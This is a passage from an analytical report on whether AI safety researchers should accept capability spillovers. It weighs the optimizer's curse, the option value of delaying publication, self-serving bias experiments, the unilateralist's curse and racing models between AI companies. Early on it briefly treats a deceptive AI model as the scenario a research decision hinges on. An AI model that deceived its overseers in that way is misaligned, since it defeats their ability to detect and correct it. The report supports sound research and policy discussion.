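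But estimates are also hard to count, because the result depends on the scale. Suppose the evidence allows any value of B from 1 to 1,000 per cent. If A is 10 per cent, C is 10 and capabilities research is responsible for 30 per cent of progress, safety research does more good than harm as long as B is below about 333 per cent. Those values make up a third of the range if each percentage point gets equal weight, which makes the case for safety research look fragile. They make up 84 per cent of it if each tenfold increase in B gets equal weight, which makes the case look robust.

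These methods are still useful for finding the scenario on which a decision depends. In the table, that scenario is the deceptive model, so the researcher should spend her time on how likely such a model is and whether her findings would expose it. Lempert's method also encourages people to invent options that do well where the existing ones fail. But as a procedure for choosing research, Lempert's method has no better record than the minimal-spillover rule. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen this way.

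### The optimizer's curse

Uncertainty causes a different problem when a researcher compares several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if her estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, because an overestimated project is more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are all 0, with independent estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures, if the true values are 1 apart, the person picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they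 are 3 apart, it is 0.07. Having more options increases the disappointment. The highest of ten estimates of projects worth 0 averages about 1.5, and the highest of a hundred about 2.5.

The person in this example has no stake in any of the projects, so the curse doesn't depend on the bias in favour of one's own work that the earlier model included. The blog post *The optimizer's curse (2026)* explains that she may well have picked the best option available, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate that came with it. That mistake matters to a researcher deciding whether to accept a spillover, because she needs to know whether the project is worth doing at all, as well as whether it is better than the others on her list.

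Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, and it works like the correction for noise in the worked model. Before looking at the estimates, she decides how good projects of this kind usually are, and she then moves each estimate towards that average, the noisier ones further. The table applies the correction to two projects under two beliefs about the average, with no bias and with true values that have a standard deviation of 1:

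| Project | Estimate | Noise τ | Corrected, if the average is 0 | Corrected, if the average is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Speculative | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

After the correction, the speculative project no longer looks better than the familiar one, but worse. If the average project does harm, the researcher should reject the speculative project altogether. The familiar project is a good choice either way, because she has such strong evidence about it that her belief about the average project hardly matters.

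This gives some support to Hendrycks. Spillovers are often the hardest part of a project to estimate, so projects that could have large ones deserve more scepticism than their estimates suggest. However, the correction supports discounting estimates in proportion to their noise, whereas a ban would exclude even the familiar project if it had any spillover. The correction is also only as good as the belief about the average, which is hard to form when nobody has a record of past spillovers. A sensible researcher who is deeply uncertain about the average might try several and prefer projects whose estimated value stays positive under most of them.

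### When simple procedures do better

A defender of the rule could answer that such corrections are too delicate for people to make, and that crude procedures often do better in practice. Other fields offer good evidence for this.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of a formula or statistical rule. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent. Experience didn't close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the people concerned. That is a reason to doubt that a long conversation about a project will improve someone's judgement of it.

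In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared a simple investment rule, dividing money equally among the assets, with 14 models that used past returns to estimate the best mix. Across seven datasets, no model consistently beat equal division, because the losses from estimation errors outweighed the gains from a better mix. They calculated that with 25 assets, the standard model and its refinements would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division.

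Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. In a portfolio of American industries, the standard model would have had a Sharpe ratio (return above a safe investment, divided by its variability) of 0.55 with hindsight. Without hindsight, its ratio was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal division. But on another set of data, the same model earned more than twice as much as equal division, and more strategies beat the benchmark than in the original study. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, found that combining equal division with estimated strategies can do better than equal division alone when there are few assets.

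Safety researchers have many projects to compare and very little data on spillovers, so they are in something like the investors' position. They also seem to be poor judges in at least one respect, since plausible arguments about which safety benchmarks track capabilities predicted the correlations badly. Some distrust of elaborate estimates is therefore reasonable.

The evidence supports the minimal-spillover rule much less directly. The formulas that beat clinicians score each patient on several facts, and somebody had to fit them to real outcomes or check them against those outcomes. The minimal-spillover rule uses one fact about a project, its effect on general capabilities, and leaves out how much the project would help safety. A medical equivalent would be to refuse an operation to everyone with high blood pressure, however much they needed it. Equal division isn't much like a ban either,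 because it puts some money into every asset. Its closest equivalent in research would be to fund all plausible projects equally, including those with spillovers.

Grove and colleagues' findings would better support a scoring rule, in which experts rate each project's likely safety benefit and spillover and a fixed formula combines the ratings. To know whether the formula worked, the field would need records of what earlier projects led to.

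### Uncertainty about holding back

General uncertainty about a project's effects doesn't by itself favour turning it down, because a researcher who does so doesn't know what will follow from that either. Developers may lack a method they turn out to need, or a less careful group may do the same work and release it with more publicity. The long-run effects of doing the project are judged against those of not doing it, so if she is clueless about one, she is equally clueless about the other.

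People nonetheless tend to treat inaction as the safe choice when they feel clueless. Greaves observes that many people sympathetic to charity give little or nothing because they want more confidence that their money will do good, not because they believe keeping it would have better consequences. A researcher may likewise feel that doing a project with a spillover needs a justification but skipping it does not. This is hard to defend on Hendrycks's own terms, since he judges procedures by their results. In the worked model, too, noise favours a ban only if the average project with a spillover is worse than its alternative.

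### Whether waiting keeps the choice open

The best reply is that wrongly withholding a method is easier to correct than wrongly publishing it. A researcher who keeps a method private can still publish it next year, but once she publishes it, she can't withdraw it from everyone who has read it. Holding back therefore has option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with more information.

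In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta defined the robustness of a first decision as the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it leaves within reach, a measure Mogensen and Thorstad describe. Suppose a method is finished and there are four possible outcomes: everyone gets it this year, everyone gets it next year, only a few trusted laboratories get it, or nobody does. If all four are acceptable, publishing now keeps one open and scores 1/4, while waiting keeps three open and scores 3/4. But if dangerous systems are so close that developers need the method this year, only the first outcome is acceptable, so publishing now scores 1 and waiting scores 0.

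The value of waiting also depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose a finished method has an 80 per cent chance of doing good worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of doing harm worth 10. Publishing now has an expected value of 8 − 2, or 6. If a year's delay reduces the benefit by a tenth but reveals for certain whether the method is harmful, the researcher can withhold it if it is. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × 9, or 7.2.

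Now suppose she has only a 20 per cent chance of learning the answer during the year, and publishes if she is still in doubt. She avoids the harm only a fifth of the time, so waiting is worth 7.2 − 1.6, or 5.6, and she should publish at once. With these figures, waiting is better than publishing at once only if her chance of finding out is above 40 per cent.

A researcher probably would not learn that much from a year of secrecy. The spillovers from adversarial training and from induction heads came to light because other people read the work and found uses for it. If she keeps a method to herself, she gets hardly any evidence about what engineers elsewhere would do with it. She could learn more by showing it to a few of them in confidence, or by watching how quickly AI advances. If another group publishes the same method during the year, she can no longer prevent the harm, and she has still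 lost the benefits of publishing earlier.

The argument from irreversibility is even weaker as a defence of the minimal-spillover rule, because the rule applies to starting projects as well as to publishing them. A researcher who finishes a project and keeps the results private can release them in a day. If she never started and the results turn out to be needed, she will take months or years to produce them. So the argument supports caution about publication more than it supports avoiding the research.

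Delay does the most harm when little time is left. If a safety method loses its value steadily over the 18 months in Gan's model, waiting a year loses two-thirds of the benefit. In the example, waiting is then worth only about 2.7, even if all the uncertainty is resolved by the end of the year, while publishing now is still worth 6. The loss may be even greater if Soares is right that alignment research has to proceed in sequence, because withholding a result also delays the work other researchers would have built on it. If a deceptive model causes a catastrophe during the year, publishing afterwards cannot reverse it.

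A large enough harm can still justify the wait. If waiting a year would lose two-thirds of the benefit but provide perfect information, it beats publishing now once the possible harm exceeds about 27, or nearly three times the possible benefit. Above 40, publishing now has a negative expected value, so a researcher who simply weighed the case would already hold back. Between those figures, publishing now is better than never publishing but worse than waiting, so she would reach the right answer only if she counted waiting as an option.

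## Incentives and motivated reasoning

A researcher deciding whether to publish has to come up with the probabilities and values that this report has so far treated as undisputed, and she often stands to gain if they favour going ahead. Hendrycks gave this as one of his reasons for a fixed rule. Conjecture made the argument more fully in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, but instead of a fixed rule it asked for a much higher standard of proof for claims that advancing capabilities will help with safety.

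### The higher standard of proof

Conjecture compares advancing capabilities with theft. Nearly everyone agrees that stealing is sometimes necessary, but someone who says so in order to take money for himself needs very good evidence. Conjecture argues that people who advance AI capabilities can likewise expect far more investment, publications and prestige than alignment research offers. Because of the money and effort behind capabilities, reasons to advance them are quicker and easier to find than reasons for caution. Conjecture concludes that the case for advancing capabilities should be "overwhelming", not just convincing.

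How easy it is to find a persuasive argument matters to a reader who can't fully check it, even though being easy to find doesn't make an argument worse. Suppose that a person who looks for a persuasive case for a project has a 30 per cent chance of finding one if the project is good and a 10 per cent chance if it is bad. If one person looks and finds a case, a reader who was 50 per cent confident that the project is good should become 75 per cent confident. If 20 people look independently, at least one will almost certainly find a case if the project is good, but there is also an 88 per cent chance that at least one will find a case if it is bad. Learning that at least one of them found a case should then raise the reader's confidence only from 50 to 53 per cent.

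High stakes are a separate reason for a demanding standard. If a project does good worth G when it works and harm worth H when it doesn't, it is worth doing only if its chance of working is above H/(G + H). When the possible harm is nine times the possible good, the threshold is 90 per cent, even for a judge with nothing to gain. Conjecture's point about incentives is a reason to trust the evidence less, which is a different adjustment. Raising the threshold because of bias as well would count the same bias twice.

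The comparison with theft also fits some decisions better than others. Conjecture said in the comments that it worried most about people who deliberately push the frontier and give safety as the reason. Christiano agreed that this was a much bigger issue than spillovers from ordinary safety research. There is a strong presumption against theft because people already know that it usually does harm. If Christiano is right that spillovers cancel only about 1 per cent of the value of safety work, there is no such presumption against a typical safety project.

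### Whether safety researchers feel these incentives

In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Shah said that Conjecture's description matched his experience neither at DeepMind nor at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where he had worked before. He expected many alignment researchers to feel other incentives more strongly:

- discomfort at the thought of contributing to a problem that could end humanity
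- pressure from their peers, who give more status to safety work than to capabilities work
- a taste for philosophical or mathematical puzzles over the chores of engineering
- a wish to do something important, which could lead to either kind of work

Shah said that peer pressure and the wish for important work affected him most. He recognised only wishful thinking among the influences on the other side. Another commenter, who had joined OpenAI, felt much more drawn to capabilities work, finding it easier to fund and more prestigious in the wider world. This person described needing a lot of willpower to resist the wish to believe that AI was less dangerous than it seemed.

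Shah also denied that people had put more effort into arguments for advancing capabilities, at least in arguments addressed to safety researchers. He thought that few people had looked for arguments in favour of speed and that many had looked for arguments against it. For caution, he could point to Katja Grace's long essay on slowing AI down and a category of forum posts about restraint. For speed, he counted a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by someone else. He later remembered two more arguments for speed, that international politics might get worse if AI came later and that AI might help with other dangers, but they didn't change his mind.

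Conjecture answered that alignment researchers are part of the wider world too. Many of them work at companies that build advanced AI, and they care about status like anyone else. Shah was willing to accept the narrower claim that researchers surrounded by people who admire capabilities work should worry about being biased towards it. But he thought alignment researchers were influenced far more by their own community's arguments than by the wider world's. As evidence, he noted that they put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10 per cent, an idea most other people considered silly.

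He also disliked appeals to the burden of proof. He wanted people to argue that closing an overhang usually does more harm than good, instead of asserting it and then asking the other side for stronger evidence. I think he is right that assigning the burden of proof cannot show whether an argument is sound.

It can only settle what to do when the arguments are inconclusive, and for that people need to know in which direction they usually err.

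### Two experiments on self-interest

Psychologists and economists have studied such errors in games that let them control what people stand to gain. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang designed one of the best-known games in 2007, and *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews the research that followed. A player chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. In one version of the game, A gives a second person $1 and B gives that person $5. In the other version, the second person's payments are swapped, so A is better for both. The player doesn't know which version she is in, but can find out for free by clicking a button.

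A player who cared about the other person would click to find out whether giving up the extra dollar would help. In the original experiment, 44 per cent of players chose without looking, even though most people in a separate group gave up the dollar when they knew it would help. Across 14 published studies of the game, Grossman and Hua count 1,492 of 3,332 people (45 per cent) who stayed ignorant, with rates ranging from 16 to 73 per cent. *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a later double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations, confirmed the original finding.

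*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a larger meta-analysis, covers 6,531 people and several variants of the game. Forty per cent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. If those who avoided the information accounted for the whole difference, about two in five of them would have been generous had they known, and the rest would have chosen selfishly anyway.

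The result is less uniform than these averages suggest. Grossman and Hua report null effects in Norwegian samples and in some games about donations and trust. They also think inattention, rather than a search for excuses, may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance. But when ignorance no longer gave players an excuse, they readily looked even though the default was not to, which is hard to explain by inattention alone.

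The second experiment is about judgement. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they didn't settle, the plaintiff received whatever a real judge had awarded after reading the same papers, which was $30,560.

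Before negotiating, the students guessed the judge's award and earned a reward for a close guess. Plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 higher than defendants on average. Exaggerating as a bargaining tactic would have reduced their chance of earning the reward, so the students seem to have believed their own side's case. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence, and also reports a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

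In an earlier version of the experiment, some students learned their role before reading the papers and others only afterwards. Those who knew their role while reading settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this comparison and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis of the old and new evidence combined favoured a model with no effect. They still considered the replication successful, because the remaining effect came entirely from the self-serving weight people gave to legal arguments. The evidence for this kind of bias is therefore weaker than the original figures suggest, and weaker than the evidence that people avoid inconvenient information.

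### From the laboratory to research decisions

These games can isolate the effect of a personal stake because the experimenters assign the roles at random. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, points out that such effects are hard to separate from other causes outside the laboratory, because negotiations usually take place in private. Most decisions about which research to do are also made in private.

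The games cannot show how large the bias is among AI researchers. The players decided within minutes, usually for small sums and among strangers. A researcher has months to think, and colleagues who may be keen to find the weak point in her argument. Her stake is much larger, which could make the bias worse. She also has no button that reveals the truth, and may still be uncertain about a spillover after every reasonable test.

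Expertise probably offers little protection against self-serving bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at 12 American law schools, note that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among practising lawyers as well as students. Landeo concludes that experience generally doesn't remove the bias. Lawyers learn how their cases end, but a safety researcher may never find out whether her work brought powerful AI closer, so she has even less chance to notice that her estimates are biased.

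### Evidence from AI companies

The financial incentives of people at AI companies are easy to document. In October 2025, for example, Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. It is much harder to show that such stakes distort anyone's judgement. If staff think their company's work is safer than outsiders think it is, they may be biased, but they may also know more about it, or have joined because they already thought so. In the exchange with Conjecture, Shah discussed the observation that people worried about AI often go to organisations that consider safety easy, because those are the ones hiring. That would make companies optimistic about safety even if nobody's opinion changed.

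Changes in one person's views are more informative. A commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a forum thread, remembered becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google, then slowly returning to their old view after leaving. Selection can't explain these changes, and new knowledge would explain the initial shift better than the return. But this is one person's recollection, and it concerns advertising rather than AI.

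Another approach is to look for cases in which a company's stated reason conflicts with its commercial interest. In early 2023, Altman argued that building general AI soon could be safer, partly because there would be less spare computing power to enable a sudden jump. A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's supply of AI chips. More chips would help OpenAI but weaken his earlier argument. This is some evidence that the decisions weren't based on the safety argument, but he may have changed his mind or had other reasons for wanting the chips.

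Anthropic is a more mixed example. In January 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds. The controls would also hold back DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. Nobody could tell from this case alone whether security or competition mattered more. But in September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that cared only about sales would have been less likely to do that, although Anthropic may have hoped for goodwill in Washington.

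The people in the original dispute also have stakes in it. Christiano was judging his own work when he put the effect of RLHF at a few days. Yet he also counted himself among the people who had done most to speed up AI, which someone making excuses would be unlikely to say. Hendrycks and Mazeika used their X-Risk Sheets to explain away spillovers from their own papers, but they were just as lenient about adversarial training, which other people had developed. Their leniency might reflect a general reluctance to condemn useful research, so it isn't good evidence of a bias towards their own.

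### Where bias enters a rule

If the bias is real and fairly large, a fixed rule would help by replacing the vague question of whether a project is good overall with a narrower one that leaves less room for selective weighing. But someone still has to apply the rule, and a researcher who badly wants to do a project can often find a definition, metric or exception that permits it while believing she is following the rule.

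She could also choose not to run the capabilities tests, so that she can truthfully say she knows of no spillover. Players do something similar when they choose not to press the button. Case-by-case judgement has the same weakness, because people can't weigh a spillover that no one has looked for.

The experiments suggest a partial remedy. In one study that Grossman and Hua describe, far fewer players stayed ignorant of the payments when they had to choose whether to see them, and fewer still when the game showed the payments unless players declined. A journal or funder could similarly expect every safety paper to report a standard set of capabilities tests, so that researchers would have to explain leaving them out.

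Moral pressure might make the problem worse. Vu, who led the meta-analysis, suggests that strongly moral language threatens people's view of themselves and so gives them more reason to avoid information, though she notes that the idea needs more systematic testing. If it is right, Conjecture's description of speeding up AI as "obviously bad" could discourage some researchers from checking whether their own projects speed it up.

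### Bias towards caution

A researcher can also be too reluctant to accept spillovers. Discomfort and peer pressure, two of the incentives on Shah's list, would make her overestimate the harm a project might do. The risk of blame also encourages caution, because critics can point to InstructGPT and the investment that followed ChatGPT but not to a safety method that a cautious researcher never developed.

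A ban makes the error permanent for a researcher with this bias. In the worked model, the bar that suits a bias of 1 in a project's favour is 2, but the bar that suits an equal bias against it is 0. The same person may feel both pressures, one from her employer and the other from her friends, and their relative strength probably varies a lot between a large AI company and a small non-profit. A uniform rule or standard of proof would correct some people's bias and add to others'.

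Supporters of the rule can have interests too. Hendrycks helped to create benchmarks in several of the areas he recommends as nearly free of spillovers, and a rule that steered researchers and money towards those areas would raise the standing of that work. This doesn't show that his judgement is biased, just as having shareholders doesn't show that Altman's is.

### Disclosure, self-criticism and outside review

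Disclosure is the usual response to a conflict of interest, and it mainly helps the audience. Babcock and colleagues report that telling negotiators about the self-serving bias did not change their guesses or how often they settled. The negotiators expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune. Similarly, a researcher who declares her shares in an AI company may be no more objective about her project afterwards.

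Readers may also struggle to know what to do with a disclosure. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that supported OpenAI with a grant, disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, then its head, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. Fowler, who quotes the disclosure in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, argues that objective third parties should re-examine the major decisions in which these people took part. Readers could tell from the disclosure that they had reason to be careful, but not whether the grant was a mistake.

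Asking people to argue against themselves worked much better in the accident experiment. Babcock and colleagues asked 23 of the 49 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The gap between the two sides' guesses averaged $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. Only one of the 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The groups were small, and some students may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Still, the exercise takes little effort, and the X-Risk Sheet already contains a similar question.

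Outside review would be more useful if the reviewers had no stake in the result. Reviewers from the same company may share the researcher's financial interest, and those from the wider safety community may share its dislike of anything that looks like capabilities work. A mixed panel could at least expose the disagreement. A complete ban adds little protection when reviewers can check the evidence themselves. The case for a ban is stronger when the estimates are mostly guesswork and everyone qualified to make them wants the project to go ahead.

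Raising the bar to offset bias requires an estimate of how large the bias is, which an AI company could get fairly easily. It could give its researchers the same project descriptions, tell a random half that each project came from their own team and the other half that it came from elsewhere, and ask both groups to estimate the safety benefit and the capabilities spillover. The difference between the groups' estimates would measure the bias that comes from belonging to the team. It would miss any bias that the whole company shares, so the company would also need estimates from people outside it.

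## Competition between researchers, companies and states

A company that measured and corrected for its researchers' bias could still contribute to a bad outcome, because a project's effect depends partly on what other people do. Competition is the last of Hendrycks's four reasons for a fixed rule. He had rival companies in mind, but a related problem arises even among safety researchers who all want the same thing.

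### Many projects with small spillovers

Suppose a thousand safety projects each bring powerful AI forward by one hour. Each researcher can truthfully say that her project's spillover is tiny, but together the projects bring powerful AI forward by about six weeks. The Frenchman in Brandt's wartime example reasoned the same way when he turned up his heating.

If each project's safety benefit is worth more than an hour of lost time, a thousand such projects are worth more than the six weeks lost in total, so the six weeks don't show that any of the projects was a mistake. When effects add up, approving every project with a positive net value gives the best total. It is an error to round a small harm down to zero while counting an equally small benefit in full.

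Spillovers that compound are harder to deal with. Suppose 100 teams are each considering a project with a safety benefit of 1, and the total harm from n projects is n²/100, because engineers can combine the spillovers. The first project adds only 0.01 of harm. If every team reasons as though it were the only one, all 100 go ahead and the harm cancels the entire benefit. The net benefit is greatest with 50 projects, which produce a benefit of 50 and a harm of 25. A team that knew 60 others were going ahead would hold back, because its own project would add 1.21 of harm for a benefit of 1. Judging a project by the difference it makes still works, provided the teams know what the others are doing.

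Case-by-case judgement fails when no single team can change the outcome. Suppose 100 teams are each considering a project that would produce 1 unit of benefit. The spillovers do no harm until 50 teams have gone ahead, when investors take notice and a rush of spending does 80 units of harm. If all 100 teams go ahead, the net benefit is 20. Each can correctly say that the rush will happen with or without its own project, so stopping would only lose 1 unit of benefit. Yet if 51 of them stopped, the net benefit would be 49. To get there, the teams would need an agreement or shared rule limiting how many go ahead, since a complete ban would produce 0.

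Christiano's estimates of the total speed-up assume that spillovers add up. The investment after ChatGPT looks more like the result of crossing a threshold, though a single product triggered it.

Researchers also argue that somebody else would soon do the same work anyway. That would reduce the harm from a spillover, but it would also reduce the safety benefit. If another team would publish the same method six months later, going ahead brings both effects forward by only six months, so the balance between them hardly changes. The argument favours going ahead mainly when the other team would produce the spillover without the benefit, as a product team might if it built the part of a method that improves capabilities and left out the part that improves safety.

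The argument also weakens when many people rely on it. Suppose ten safety teams could each produce a result, one month apart. If only the first team refuses, the result comes a month later, and if any other team refuses alone, nothing changes. If all ten refuse, it comes at least ten months later, unless an outsider produces it sooner. Habryka relied on the same point in his reply to Christiano about Schulman and RLHF. A shared rule can therefore achieve more than the sum of separate refusals, but only for work that companies wouldn't soon do for profit.

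### The unilateralist's curse

One team can sometimes do the harm alone by publishing a dangerous method, even if every other team withholds it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who care only about the common good and can each take an action that affects all the others. If each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take such actions more often than is best.

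This happens because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If 20 teams each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful release to be good, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse at auctions, where the person who most overvalues an item tends to win it and so may pay too much. An EA Forum article gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of the unilateralist's curse.

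Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position would not. A group can follow it by discussing the decision first, voting, or agreeing to defer to one another's views. A team that can't consult anyone can still ask why nobody else has acted. Suppose releasing a method is as likely to be good as harmful, and each team judges correctly 95 per cent of the time. A team that judges the release good should be 95 per cent confident if it knows nothing about the other teams' judgements. If it learns that one equally competent team disagreed, its confidence should fall to 50 per cent, and after a second disagreement to 5 per cent. Silence from other teams is weaker evidence, because they may not have thought of the method.

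Group decisions can also be too cautious. If any of the 20 teams could veto a release, and each had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a good release for a harmful one, they would block 64 per cent of good releases. A majority vote would almost eliminate both errors if the teams' mistakes were independent.

That assumption matters a great deal, and EA Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* also describes people who decide independently. Suppose instead that there is a 4 per cent chance that all 20 teams share a mistaken belief, and that independent errors bring each team's total chance of a mistake to 5 per cent. The chance that somebody releases the method falls from 64 to 22 per cent. But a vote gives much less protection than before, because every team would vote the wrong way if they shared the mistaken belief.

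The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes the recommendation and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. The post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents. A team that takes the other teams' judgements into account, as in the calculation above, avoids much of the curse.

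The curse gives some support to the minimal-spillover rule, but the rule would have to change behaviour a lot. If it reduced each team's chance of a harmful release from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, there would still be an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 teams would make such a release. Like the argument from irreversibility, the curse is a stronger argument against hasty publication than against starting a project.

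Discussion can correct a mistaken judgement among people with the same aims, but it helps less when companies understand the danger equally well and each still wants to be first.

### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has skill c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of care s between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

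A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. A team that takes slightly more care benefits only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The extra care also reduces its chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and each lost win costs it e × s. The gain and the loss balance when 1/n = es/μ, so each team chooses

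s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a care level of one half, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If e is halved, two teams take full care. A larger μ also helps, because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

Suppose everyone's skill is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader who takes care s, the second team must reduce its own care to just below s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s. The leader therefore takes care Δ/e, the most it can take without provoking a challenge. With two teams and μ and e equal to 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when no team knows any team's skill. The risk is higher because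 leaders with a close rival take less care, and the extra care taken by leaders with a larger lead doesn't make up for it. In this example, the risk is also 67 per cent if each team knows only its own skill.

*Racing to the precipice* presents as surprising its finding that information increases risk. In its model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are, but they choose their level of care only once and never see whether a rival has slowed down. The finding may not count against transparency between AI companies, because a company that can watch its rivals and respond has a reason to hold back that these teams lack.

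### When rivals can respond

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on companies to "pace the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) then asked, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when two profit-seeking companies would do so without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. If the more advanced company is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

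The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual risk:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and they can't sustain joint pacing from the threshold.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing its behaviour alone.
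- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where both companies would prefer pacing but could be stuck in a race. A company with a small lead that slows down until a committed racer catches up, and then races again, earns 0.3396 in the model's units, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down first therefore leaves the company worse off unless the rival also intends to slow down.

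The threat of a future race can sustain pacing. Each company keeps pace with the threshold as long as the other does, and races forever if the other starts racing. This works less well when companies can hide their progress. If a new model becomes visible only after a lag L, a company that cheats can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the other numbers unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time, beyond which pacing fails. If the hazard is 0.6, the maximum drops to about 0.09. Companies that are only moderately afraid of disaster therefore need to detect cheating much sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag.

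Cooperation is easier in the model because there are only two companies, they agree about the risk, and both can see exactly how far capability is ahead of safety. But the companies also care only about their own profits and ignore the harm to everyone else, which makes cooperation harder. Safety improves at the same speed whatever the companies do, so the model can't show how spillovers from safety research would affect the race.

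Trust matters as well as speed of detection. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which stopping is permanent and each company suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make matters worse, because a company that will quickly see its rival stop has less reason to stop first. This problem disappears if detection is faster still.

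### Rules that rivals can check

Competitors can reciprocate each other's restraint more easily when it follows simple public rules. If a company promises to go ahead with research only when its own estimates favour doing so, a rival can't tell whether a new project reflects an honest estimate or a broken promise. A limit on the size of training runs leaves less room for argument about whether the company has kept its promise.

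Suppose two companies agree to match each other's pace and to abandon the agreement at the first sign of cheating. If innocent behaviour has a 10 per cent chance of looking like a breach each month, the agreement has only a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year, even if neither company cheats. If the monthly chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent, it has an 89 per cent chance. A more forgiving agreement would survive longer, but it would also give a company that cheats more time before the other withdraws.

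*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) sets out three conditions for restraint between countries. Each country must be able to credibly threaten to restart, monitoring must be strong enough to deter cheating without its burden outweighing the benefits of cooperation, and the follower must need longer to catch up than the leader needs to respond. The last condition becomes harder to meet as the follower gets closer to the leader, so an agreement that works at first may need stricter monitoring later.

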